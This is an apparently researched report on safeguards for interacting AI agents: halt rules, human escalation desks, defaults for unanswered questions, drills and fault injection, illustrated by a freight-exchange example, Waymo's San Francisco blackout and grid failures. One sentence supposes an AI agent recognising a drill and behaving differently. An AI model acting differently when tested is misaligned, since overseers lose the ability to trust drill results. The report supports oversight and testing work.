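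Requiring two of the three officers to approve a halt, instead of one, makes misuse less likely. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given officer's account, they could start a halt in about 3% of years when one account is enough, and in about 0.03% when two are needed. These figures assume that the accounts are compromised independently, which wouldn't be true if all three officers used the same login provider.

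The exchange can combine the two rules, because starting a halt is more urgent than extending one. The automatic trigger or any one officer could start a five-minute halt, and two officers would have to approve an extension. A false alarm or a stolen account would then halt the agents for only five minutes, and the response to a real emergency wouldn't have to wait for a second officer's approval.

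The measurement that triggers a halt needs protection too. Market-wide halts in US share trading depend on the S&P 500, which a single company calculates. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found the index reliable but still recommended that an independent organisation calculate it as well, and the company said it planned to arrange this. On the freight exchange, the companies' own counts of missing replies could be the second measurement. If the exchange reported 1,200 unanswered requests but the companies together counted only 50, the officers would have good reason to refuse an extension.

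## Escalating to humans without overwhelming them

In a crisis, agents pass many more decisions to people, so the duty officers who decide whether to extend a halt will have other work too. Escalation works well when agents ask for help at different times. The best record of what happens when many machines ask at once comes from San Francisco's driverless taxis. A freight exchange's help desk could fail in the same way, although one company ran all the taxis and the crisis was not between owners.

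### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When a car's software was uncertain, it could send a request to a remote assistant, an employee who answers cars' queries but doesn't steer them, and wait for confirmation that the car could cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

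Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and by Waymo's account the cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for human help rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back, according to its response to California's regulators (Waymo, 2026).

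Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 of the taxis stalled. That is probably the number of stops, not cars, because Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, and the car couldn't continue without outside help. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand.

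Both sides' numbers can be right, since a fleet can cross thousands of intersections safely and still do harm at a few. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city thinks many incidents went unreported because its staff had more urgent work.

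A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on this line. Yet the dispatchers' calls, even including hold time, would have kept one line busy for only about half of those five hours. Two or three people assigned only to this line could probably have answered nearly all the calls promptly, though they would still have needed someone to move the cars.

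An earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, had been a warning. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

### How the queue grows

Suppose each of the 200 freight agents asks the help desk three questions an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. The desk receives 600 questions an hour and its 30 staff can answer 900. On average 20 of them are busy, so the desk looks well staffed.

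Then the storm multiplies the questions by six, to 3,600 an hour. Reviewers can answer 900 an hour, so the queue grows by 2,700 an hour. After ten minutes, 450 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour for an answer.

| Length of surge | Questions waiting | Wait for a new question | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 450 | 30 minutes | 1½ hours |
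| 30 minutes | 1,350 | 1½ hours | 4½ hours |
| 1 hour | 2,700 | 3 hours | 9 hours |

If questions arrive at rate λ and the desk can answer them at rate μ, the wait after a surge of length t is (λ/μ − 1)t. Here λ is four times μ, so every minute of the surge adds three minutes to the wait. Recovery is slow because the desk can answer only 300 more questions an hour than it normally receives.

These figures assume that an agent keeps asking new questions while it waits. A Waymo car can't do that, since it stands still until someone answers. If each freight agent could have only one open question, the queue could never exceed 200. The desk answers 15 questions a minute, so each agent would get an answer about every 13 minutes. During the surge, an agent needs help again a little over three minutes after each answer, so it would wait for the other ten. Limiting agents to one question keeps the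 queue short but leaves them idle three-quarters of the time. Such waits would be dangerous for a car stopped in an intersection, though harmless for an agent comparing prices.

Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for the blackout. Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

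Poor organisation can make the delays worse than understaffing alone would. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the industry lacks adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front is the last to get an answer, the cars behind it stay stuck even after they get theirs.

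### Sizing the desk and reducing the questions

A desk should have enough people for the number of questions that may arrive at once, which is hard to predict from the daily average. If all 200 freight agents ask something at the same time, 30 people need more than 13 minutes to reach the last one. Answering everyone within four minutes would take 100 people. At €40 an hour, the extra 70 would cost about €24.5 million a year around the clock, more than the €20 million assumed earlier for an unchecked crisis. The ten companies could instead each keep seven trained people on call, but those people would arrive after the queue had formed, so the desk also needs ways to receive fewer questions.

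The most effective measure is to answer identical questions once. In the storm, most agents need to find out whether the port is closed and for how long. If one announcement answers three-quarters of the 3,600 hourly questions, 900 an hour remain, which is exactly what the desk can handle. Waymo has since adopted a version of this. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests.

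Sharing an answer also spreads any mistake in it. If someone wrongly announces that the port will reopen at noon, 200 agents will plan around it, so it makes sense for a second person to check any answer that goes to everyone. Software must also recognise when questions are identical. This is easy if agents fill in a form with the port, the carrier and the booking number, and harder if each writes a paragraph in its own words.

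The desk should then rank the remaining questions by how much depends on the answer. If a tenth of the 3,600 questions are urgent, they take up 360 of the desk's 900 answers an hour and hardly wait. A question that holds up other agents should also move up, as the blocked robotaxis suggest. As with rate limits, the ranking must rest on facts the exchange can check. Waymo told the city in March that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, but it wouldn't say when it would have more staff.

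Outside callers should have their own staff. An ambulance crew cannot join the queue of cars waiting for a human, and its problem may be the most serious. If the freight desk reserved three of its 30 people for hospitals, ports and the police, it could take 90 such calls an hour and would lose only a tenth of its capacity to handle agents' calls.

Someone also has to notice the surge early. Waymo's service stopped about an hour after requests jumped, and the company now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. On the freight exchange, a surge adds 45 questions a minute to the queue. An alert set at 60 waiting questions would sound after 80 seconds, when a new question would still wait only four minutes. The alert could call in the reserve staff and stop agents from asking minor questions.

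### What the agent does if nobody answers

Even a well-run desk will leave questions unanswered in a surge. If the desk can answer 900 of 3,600 questions and the rest expire, the rule for what agents do without an answer decides three-quarters of the cases. In a crisis, this rule matters more than the staff do, though designers may think of it as a detail for rare occasions.

Waiting, as Waymo's cars did, is a sensible rule for one car during a brief delay, but it fails the tests for a safe default when hundreds of cars follow it and the delay grows. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach staff in time. The office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. A rule for lost connections may also not cover cases where the connection works but the person at the other end is busy. According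 to Smith, a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

Each question should therefore carry a time limit and a default, which the companies agree on beforehand.

| Question from a freight agent | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar offers should it take? | 2 minutes | Take the cheaper one |
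| May it pay more than its price limit? | Until the contract carrier's last booking time | Keep to the limit and book the contract carrier |
| Should it give up a truck that another company also claims? | 10 minutes | Keep the last booking that both sides acknowledged |
| Which of two hospitals' shipments gets the last truck? | 5 minutes, then 5 more with a named deputy | Send the one with the earlier medical deadline |

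An agent must never gain authority because its request went unanswered. If an unanswered request to exceed a price limit counted as approved, a surge of requests would lift the limit for most agents when it was most needed. A carrier that wanted higher prices could also flood the desk with questions on purpose.

The first question in the table probably shouldn't go to a person. If an agent can safely choose the cheaper offer after two minutes of silence, it can usually do so at once. Writing down the defaults therefore also helps identify questions that the desk never needed. Waymo reached a similar conclusion about some of its confirmation checks, and now wants its cars to cross dark intersections more decisively. But the checks existed to catch mistakes, so a car that asks less often may cross when it shouldn't.

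When a time limit runs out, the agent should withdraw the question so that nobody spends time on a decision it has already made. The agent must also check that a late answer still applies before acting on it, because a person may approve a truck that was free half an hour ago but has since been taken.

### What regulators did in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department may limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's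 *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates the first public draft of these rules to April 2025, eight months before the blackout. So officials had foreseen that emergency crews would need a quick answer, but the rule came into force too late to help the crews who waited on hold.

A state law signed on 30 September 2026 addresses the queueing problem more directly. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. If a whole fleet fails in a way that may endanger traffic, the company will have to tell local authorities where its cars are. The law takes effect in July 2028. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability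 Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, cites the blackout as a reason for the law.

One weakness of the law is that each company works out the largest number from its own hazard analysis and planning. A company that had never imagined a citywide blackout would set the number too low and still comply. The law also makes an exception for wider failures of the mobile network, which a large disaster may well cause.

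The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions. It approved the company's expansion to more of California on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trams, citing the blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the review's scope because the motor vehicle department is responsible for safe driving on public roads. San Francisco had asked the commission to take up disaster planning early in its new rulemaking, with requirements that grow with the fleet. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, has sections on permits, exemptions and airports but none on emergency plans.

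Engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, also want extra conditions for fleets above a certain size. The freight desk example supports this. If each agent sends three questions an hour, 30 people can serve 300 agents on an ordinary day, so a company could add another 100 agents before anyone noticed a delay. It would then have no spare capacity for a storm.

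### How well people respond

People under pressure can answer quickly but badly, and the calculation so far counts any answer that arrives in time as useful. If the 30 staff spent 30 seconds on each question instead of two minutes, they could answer 3,600 an hour and there would be no queue. A manager who watched only the queue would think the desk had coped, even though nobody had considered the questions properly.

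Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can check and the checking turns into a formality. People come to trust the machine's suggestions and stop forming their own view, and after many requests they approve by reflex. In time they may lose the skills needed to spot an error. All this can happen long before a failure gets through, so a record without failures is weak evidence that the oversight works.

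Reid and colleagues start by limiting each reviewer's workload, with a lower limit for riskier decisions. The company tracks how long questions wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. When the workload exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more people. At two minutes a question, the limit for each reviewer at the freight desk would be 30 an hour, and probably lower for someone on an eight-hour shift. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people to keep them in practice, and planting known errors among the questions to see whether reviewers catch them.

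Careful people also make mistakes, which an agent may not catch. Robotaxi companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a safeguard that relied on an untested human response. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise such a push and counter it with steps they already knew.

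The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested the nose-down push in a simulator without the false sensor readings that caused it in the accidents, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings such readings set off, including a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews in the accidents did face these warnings, and they didn't react as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts together affect pilots' responses, and that regulators develop better ways to check such assumptions.

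A freight exchange would repeat the error if it based its estimate of two minutes per answer on a quiet afternoon, when questions came one at a time. In the storm, the same person would have hundreds of questions waiting, an alarm about the exchange's traffic and a hospital on the telephone. If answers then took four minutes, the desk's capacity would fall to 450 an hour, and after a ten-minute surge a new question would wait 70 minutes instead of 30. Some actions are too urgent to wait for any desk. Spain's grid operators had the same difficulty in the blackout of April 2025, when they had to switch some voltage-control equipment by hand.

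### Escalation between governments

Some crises between agents would cross borders, and government officials would then need to talk to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help if, for example, trading agents from both countries were driving a market down and each government suspected the other of an attack.

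A communication channel helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, shortly after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. A government may stay silent because it is still finding out what happened, or because it doesn't want to appear to give in. The other side can easily take that silence for hostility.

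The two governments could reduce this danger with a rule like the one the freight agents need. They could name the officials on call at each hour and agree that a first reply can simply confirm that they have received the message and are looking into it. They could also agree what each will do after, say, an hour without a reply, such as pausing its own agents in the affected market. As on the freight exchange, a lack of reply should not entitle either side to do anything it wasn't already entitled to do before it called.

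## Testing safeguards before they are needed

Two governments could agree on a sound rule for unanswered calls and then discover in the first emergency that one of the telephone numbers is out of date. Drills can find such faults earlier, although they don't measure how likely a crisis is. A drill sets off a safeguard on purpose to check that it triggers, that every party receives the signal and obeys it, that the side effects are bearable and that normal operation resumes.

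The more parties that have to handle a halt notice, the less likely it is that all of them will obey. If each of the ten freight companies handles a notice correctly 99% of the time, all ten do so only about 90% of the time. If each of the 200 agents had to handle the notice separately, with the same reliability, all of them would succeed only about 13% of the time.

### The US exchanges' Saturday drills

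US stock exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, on Saturdays, when no real trading takes place. The 2026 calendar from OPRA (2025), which distributes options prices, lists drills on 11 April, 25 July, 12 September and 5 December. All four cover the 15-minute halts, and the September drill also covers the halt that closes the market for the rest of the day.

Preparing for a test can reveal problems before the test begins. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports that in June 2019, while preparing their first test of how to reopen the morning after a full-day halt, the exchanges found that they planned to do so in several different ways. They also found that one of the shared data systems would have rejected the official closing prices after such a halt, because it classed them as trades. An exchange that tested only its own systems could easily have missed both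 problems.

In March 2020, the exchanges agreed to reopen with their normal opening procedures, so an exchange with early trading hours would use them instead of waiting until 9:30 a.m. The NYSE filed its version of the rule on 16 March, according to a Federal Register notice. This was nine months after the discovery and the same day as the third real halt that month. If share prices had fallen 20% a week earlier, the exchanges might have had to improvise a common reopening overnight. They tested the new procedure successfully in September 2020 and saw no need to repeat the test in 2021, because the reopening was now the same as the opening on any other morning. That reasoning no longer applies if the normal procedure changes.

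A drill can't find faults at firms that don't take part. The exchanges originally had to join only two of the four drills a year, and participation was optional for most brokers. In 2018, NYSE made one drill a year compulsory for certain designated firms. In 2021, the Working Group recommended that the other exchanges do the same. It also recommended that each designated firm attest that it could process the halt and resume messages and the related market data, and then send orders in its usual way. The proposed wording would also let a firm attest instead that it had only tried to do these things.

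The rules the SEC approved in 2022 are stricter. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), a firm that couldn't process a message must report which one and, if it knows, why. NYSE must join every drill, which its first proposal hadn't required. The exchanges must also review the circuit breaker whenever the market falls more than 5%, so they can learn from days when it nearly tripped.

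The real halts of March 2020 exposed gaps that years of drills had not revealed. Options exchanges let through about 5,000 trades after the halts began and had to cancel them. CME didn't receive the share markets' data feeds, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute late. A drill that checks whether recipients process a message can't reveal that someone is missing from the list of recipients. The freight exchange should therefore first list everyone who has to stop, including carriers and any second exchange, and check that they all receive the notice.

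### Fault injection

Safe defaults and fallback protocols have to work when something is broken, so engineers test them by deliberately causing a failure and observing the response, a method called fault injection. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down servers in the live service to confirm that new ones replace them. An exchange that books real trucks should run these tests on a copy of its system first.

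A lost confirmation is a good first fault to inject. An agent that tries to book a truck and receives no confirmation may book a second one if it tries again, or have none if it assumes the booking succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) caused such interruptions in software that carries out a language model's actions, such as updating a support ticket. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, versions without the full safeguards performed the action more than once 117 times, while the fully protected version never did. That version gave each action a fixed identifier so the receiving system could recognise and ignore repeats.

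Xu then switched off the step where the software checks the receiving system's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't tell whether the action had happened. This version would have passed a drill that only counted duplicate bookings, even though it couldn't recover.

Xu counted the actions from a separate record kept at the receiving end, which is the right place to look when the agent software's own log may be wrong. Testing the unprotected versions was just as important, because if they had also produced no duplicates, the protected version's perfect score would have shown only that the fault was harmless. The experiment also measured side effects. Full protection cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh and left 75 of 100 trials unresolved when the software couldn't save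 its own records.

Messages between agents can also arrive late or incomplete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tampered with messages in teams of agents that worked on 100 tasks, including software repairs and website administration. Across more than 29,000 runs, they injected 15,882 faults, and 80% of the affected runs failed, though some would have failed anyway. Failures caused by a missed deadline always gave an immediate sign of trouble, but when part of a message was missing, 76% of the failures gave none, because the remaining text still looked normal.

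Other experiments also found that a plausible but defective answer is more dangerous than no answer, so a company that tests its agents only against outages is testing the easier case. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests when a tool failed outright, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports that cutting replies short did the most damage of any fault in its collection, yet attempts to diagnose this fault were right only 4.3% of the time.

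The freight exchange should also inject contradictions, such as one source reporting that the port is open and another that it is closed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes contradictory evidence among its seven kinds of fault, and repeats the same schedule of faults for each design so that the comparison doesn't depend on luck. The fault rate applies to each step, which makes long tasks much harder. At a rate of 10%, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

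Small delays can also grow. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. This slowed the team's work by an average of 59 times the injected delay, but the median was only 6.6 times, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) also injected floods of repeated messages and endless loops between agents, which would be a suitable test for a rate limit.

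How a team is arranged seems to matter more than the model it runs on. When Zhou and colleagues gave the worker agent a second, direct route to the agent that makes the final decision, 53% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with about 3% without that route. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of the failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and that a model six times the size kept no larger share of its score. These models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may cope better. But Jia and colleagues found that more advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they follow instructions so strictly. Teams therefore still need drills, even when their models score well on ordinary benchmarks.

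A good final result can also hide a broken safeguard. In one set of runs by Zhou and colleagues, every team with the second route completed its task, but in 97% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. When the same fault also affected the second route, all 18 runs failed. A reviewer should therefore check the intermediate steps and ask for a run in which the second route fails as well.

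All these teams had a single designer and a common goal, so the experiments did not test what happens when a rival's agent ignores a halt. The freight exchange would have to test that itself, for instance by blocking the halt notice to one company's 20 agents and recording how long they keep sending requests.

### Planting errors for human reviewers

Airport security already plants errors to test its staff, with software that inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

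Suppose the freight desk plants 50 faulty requests in a month, such as a truck for the wrong port, and the staff stop 45 of them. Their measured catch rate is 90%, but with only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The desk can also use the measured rate to estimate how many real errors get through. If the staff stopped 180 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 200 in total, and they missed about 20. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

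The desk should plant errors during a simulated storm as well as on quiet days, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of them when the queue is long. It also has to count the correct requests that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If a reviewer approves a request containing a planted error, software must cancel it before it reaches a carrier.

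AI models that check other agents' work need the same test. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

### Drills on a live system and restarts from zero

A test copy never matches the real system exactly. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, therefore rehearses one emergency measure on the live grid by cutting voltage slightly, which reduces the power customers draw. IESO's *Reminder* (2026) announced a 3% cut for one hour on 23 July and a 5% cut for another hour. IESO expected the public to notice little or nothing. The drills are mandatory and, according to IESO (2026), show how much power each cut saves, reveal faulty equipment and keep staff familiar with the procedure.

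The freight exchange could run a similarly mild drill by limiting every agent to three requests a minute for ten minutes on a quiet day. Since agents normally send four, total traffic should fall from 800 requests a minute to 600. A company that ignored the limit would stand out, because its agents would send 80 requests a minute instead of 60. A limit of eight would not test compliance, because agents normally send fewer than that anyway.

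Restarting a power grid after a total blackout is much harder to rehearse. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any, so operators keep some that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a diesel generator. These supply the power to start the others. North American reliability standards require a test of each such unit at least once every three years, including whether it can start without help from the grid. Operators don't black out a whole region for practice, so they check most of the remaining sequence by simulation. If a restart took ten independent steps and each worked 98% of the time, all ten would work only about 82% of the time.

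A full restart is easier to test in software, because engineers can switch off a complete test copy and start it again. On the freight exchange, such a test might reveal that the login service needs a database that staff can start only after logging in. The test should include all 200 simulated agents trying to reconnect, because a restart that works with no traffic may fail when the agents return.

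### What a passed drill leaves open

Five years of quarterly drills without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem. A safeguard that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the exchange would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Automated fault injection can provide that many, but drills with people can't.

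Drills also leave out much of the stress of a crisis. No money is at stake in a Saturday drill, so it can't test for the magnet effect. IESO sensibly postpones its voltage test if grid conditions are unfavourable, so the test never takes place on a difficult day. An AI agent may also recognise a drill and behave differently in it. A drill can confirm that trading stops without showing that stopping helps. Even after four real halts, the SEC considered the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market.

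The greatest limitation is that people inject only the faults they have thought of. These usually come from a hazard analysis, which misses many, and AgentChaos's 65 fault settings are also limited to what its designers thought of. Combining faults extends the list somewhat. One team of agents in the AgentChaos tests lost up to 86 percentage points when several faults occurred together, compared with an average of about 49 across all fault settings on a comparable test. The exchange could also let outsiders choose the faults, and it could keep the dates of some drills secret from staff.

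### An acceptance checklist

The freight exchange should write down what counts as a pass before each drill, or people will be tempted to accept whatever happens. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends specifying for each scenario which fallback should start, how much loss of performance is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It advises running such tests at least monthly. A reviewer for the exchange could use the following list.

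| Safeguard | Drill | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Block all confirmations for two hours | The exchange's log shows no new requests after two minutes of silence, about 20 releases a minute after an hour, and a gradual return |
| Fallback protocol | Silence one carrier, and send half a message from another | Both sides' booking lists match afterwards, and agents rejected the incomplete message |
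| Rate limit | Send 2,800 requests in a minute, 500 of them from one agent | The exchange answered urgent bookings first, and the runaway agent got no more than its 40 |
| Circuit breaker | Push unanswered requests above 1,200, then repeat with one company's notice blocked | The time each company stopped, the requests that arrived after the halt, any loads that missed their departure, and a restart without a second halt |
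| Escalation | Send 3,600 questions in an hour, with 50 planted errors | The longest wait for an urgent answer, the share of planted errors caught, and what agents did when nobody answered |
| Restart | Switch off the whole test copy and start it again | The time to the first confirmed booking, peak traffic, and no lost or duplicate bookings |

For each row, the reviewer should also ask for a run without the safeguard, to confirm that the fault does harm. The reviewer should also ask for records from someone other than the party being tested. The results should name the version of every participating agent. If a company later moves its agents to a new model, its earlier pass no longer counts, and it should repeat the drill before those agents return to the exchange.

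## Whether markets, aviation and power grids show that designing ahead works

A safeguard can pass every drill and still fail in its first real crisis. Interacting AI agents have not had such a crisis yet, so the closest evidence comes from stock exchanges, aircraft and power grids. The value of each case as evidence depends on how much incident data the designers had and whether the safeguard worked when people first needed it. If the designers could learn from decades of accidents, their success is only weak evidence that safeguards can be designed well before any accidents have happened.

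### Load shedding and the blackout of 1965

When customers use more power than the power stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' spin, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Load shedding cuts off some customers to stop this fall before power stations disconnect and deepen the shortage, as many did when Europe's grid split in 2006.

Utilities widely adopted automatic load shedding after a blackout on 9 November 1965. The Federal Power Commission (1965), then the US regulator, traced the blackout to a backup relay at a hydroelectric plant in Ontario. A relay disconnects a line when it detects a fault or an overload, and this one disconnected one of five lines to Toronto. The power moved to the other four lines and pushed them above their relays' limits, so they disconnected in under three seconds. The plant's output then surged into New York State. About 30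 million people lost electricity, some for more than half a day.

Utilities were slow to adopt automatic load shedding. After another blackout in 1967, a witness told the U.S. Senate that only one of the 12 utilities in the mid-Atlantic power pool could shed load automatically. The pool's dispatchers had ordered a voltage cut to reduce demand, but it came too late to help. In 1968, General Electric published a guide to load shedding that GE Vernova's *Load Shedding and Underfrequency Relays* still lists.

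A plan from WECC, which coordinates the grid in western North America, illustrates the method. The normal frequency there is 60 Hz. Relays cut off 5.3% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.1 Hz, another 5.9% at 58.9 Hz, and three more blocks at lower frequencies, for a total of about 31%. If the grid has no reserve and loses a power station that supplied 10% of demand, the first block reduces the shortage to 4.7%, so the frequency falls more slowly. The second turns the shortage into a small surplus, and the frequency recovers. Each relay measures the local frequency and acts in about a quarter of a second, without receiving a message or any information about the cause.

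### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. The line was working normally again within 80 milliseconds. But according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, the disturbance made the voltage control at the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm unstable, and its output dropped by 737 MW. A steam turbine at the Little Barford power station shut down, removing another 244 MW, and small local generators disconnected about 150 MW. The grid had lost more than 1,130 MW in about a second, but its operator held reserves for only 1,000 MW.

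The frequency then fell so fast that another 350 to 430 MW of small generators disconnected. They were set to treat a rapid fall as a sign that they had lost their connection to the main grid. The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, but a minute after the lightning a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down. When the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, the first stage of load shedding cut off 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers. The frequency began to recover within a fifth of a second and was back at 50 Hz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

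*GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, a partnership of government, regulator and industry, concludes that load shedding worked broadly as expected. This is fair, although the first stage cut only about 4% of demand instead of the planned 5%. Roughly 550 MW of small generation was also lost at that moment, probably because it was connected to the same local lines that the relays switched off. The net relief was only about 350 MW, or 39% of the demand disconnected. The scheme could tolerate a weak first stage because it had eight more, which could have brought the total cut to as much as 60% of demand. It had also been tested in May 2008, when Britain lost a comparable amount of generation.

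The longest delays came from a different safeguard. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) describes how 29 trains shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for only 33 seconds, but 22 of the trains couldn't restart until a technician arrived with a laptop. Only 18 technicians were available at first. Train companies cancelled 371 services and cut short another 220.

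On trains with older software, drivers could reset the system themselves. Siemens, the manufacturer, removed that option in a newer version because a driver might unknowingly switch power back on to a dangerous fault. This was a sensible precaution against a fault inside one train, but the supply frequency is the same for every train, so all those with the same software locked at once. The Office of Rail and Road found that this collective response followed the software's design, although nobody had explicitly intended it. Most other trains kept running, and the standard for railway power supplies allows frequencies down to 47 Hz.

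### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, which load shedding couldn't fix. Frequency depends on the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid, but voltage is local. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power.

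Shortly after noon, power flows in the Iberian grid began to oscillate. The operators damped the oscillations with standard measures, such as reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. But Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that these measures also raised the voltage, because they left the lines more lightly loaded. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

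From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Each plant that disconnected to protect itself stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. More than 2.5 GW of generation went offline in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

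By 12:33:19 the frequency had fallen far enough to start load shedding in Spain and Portugal, and it worked as designed. But the customers it cut off had also been absorbing reactive power. According to Bialek, losing them pushed the voltage up further and made more generators disconnect. Five seconds later, the last link to France failed and the grid collapsed. Both countries lost their entire load, about 31.5 GW according to Digital Substation, and some areas of Spain had no power for 16 hours.

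ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. They found no single cause, but several weaknesses they identified limited how quickly or strongly the grid could respond to voltage changes. Spain's operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Load shedding began just 22 seconds after the first large disconnection, so nobody had time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically and preparing emergency plans for fast voltage changes.

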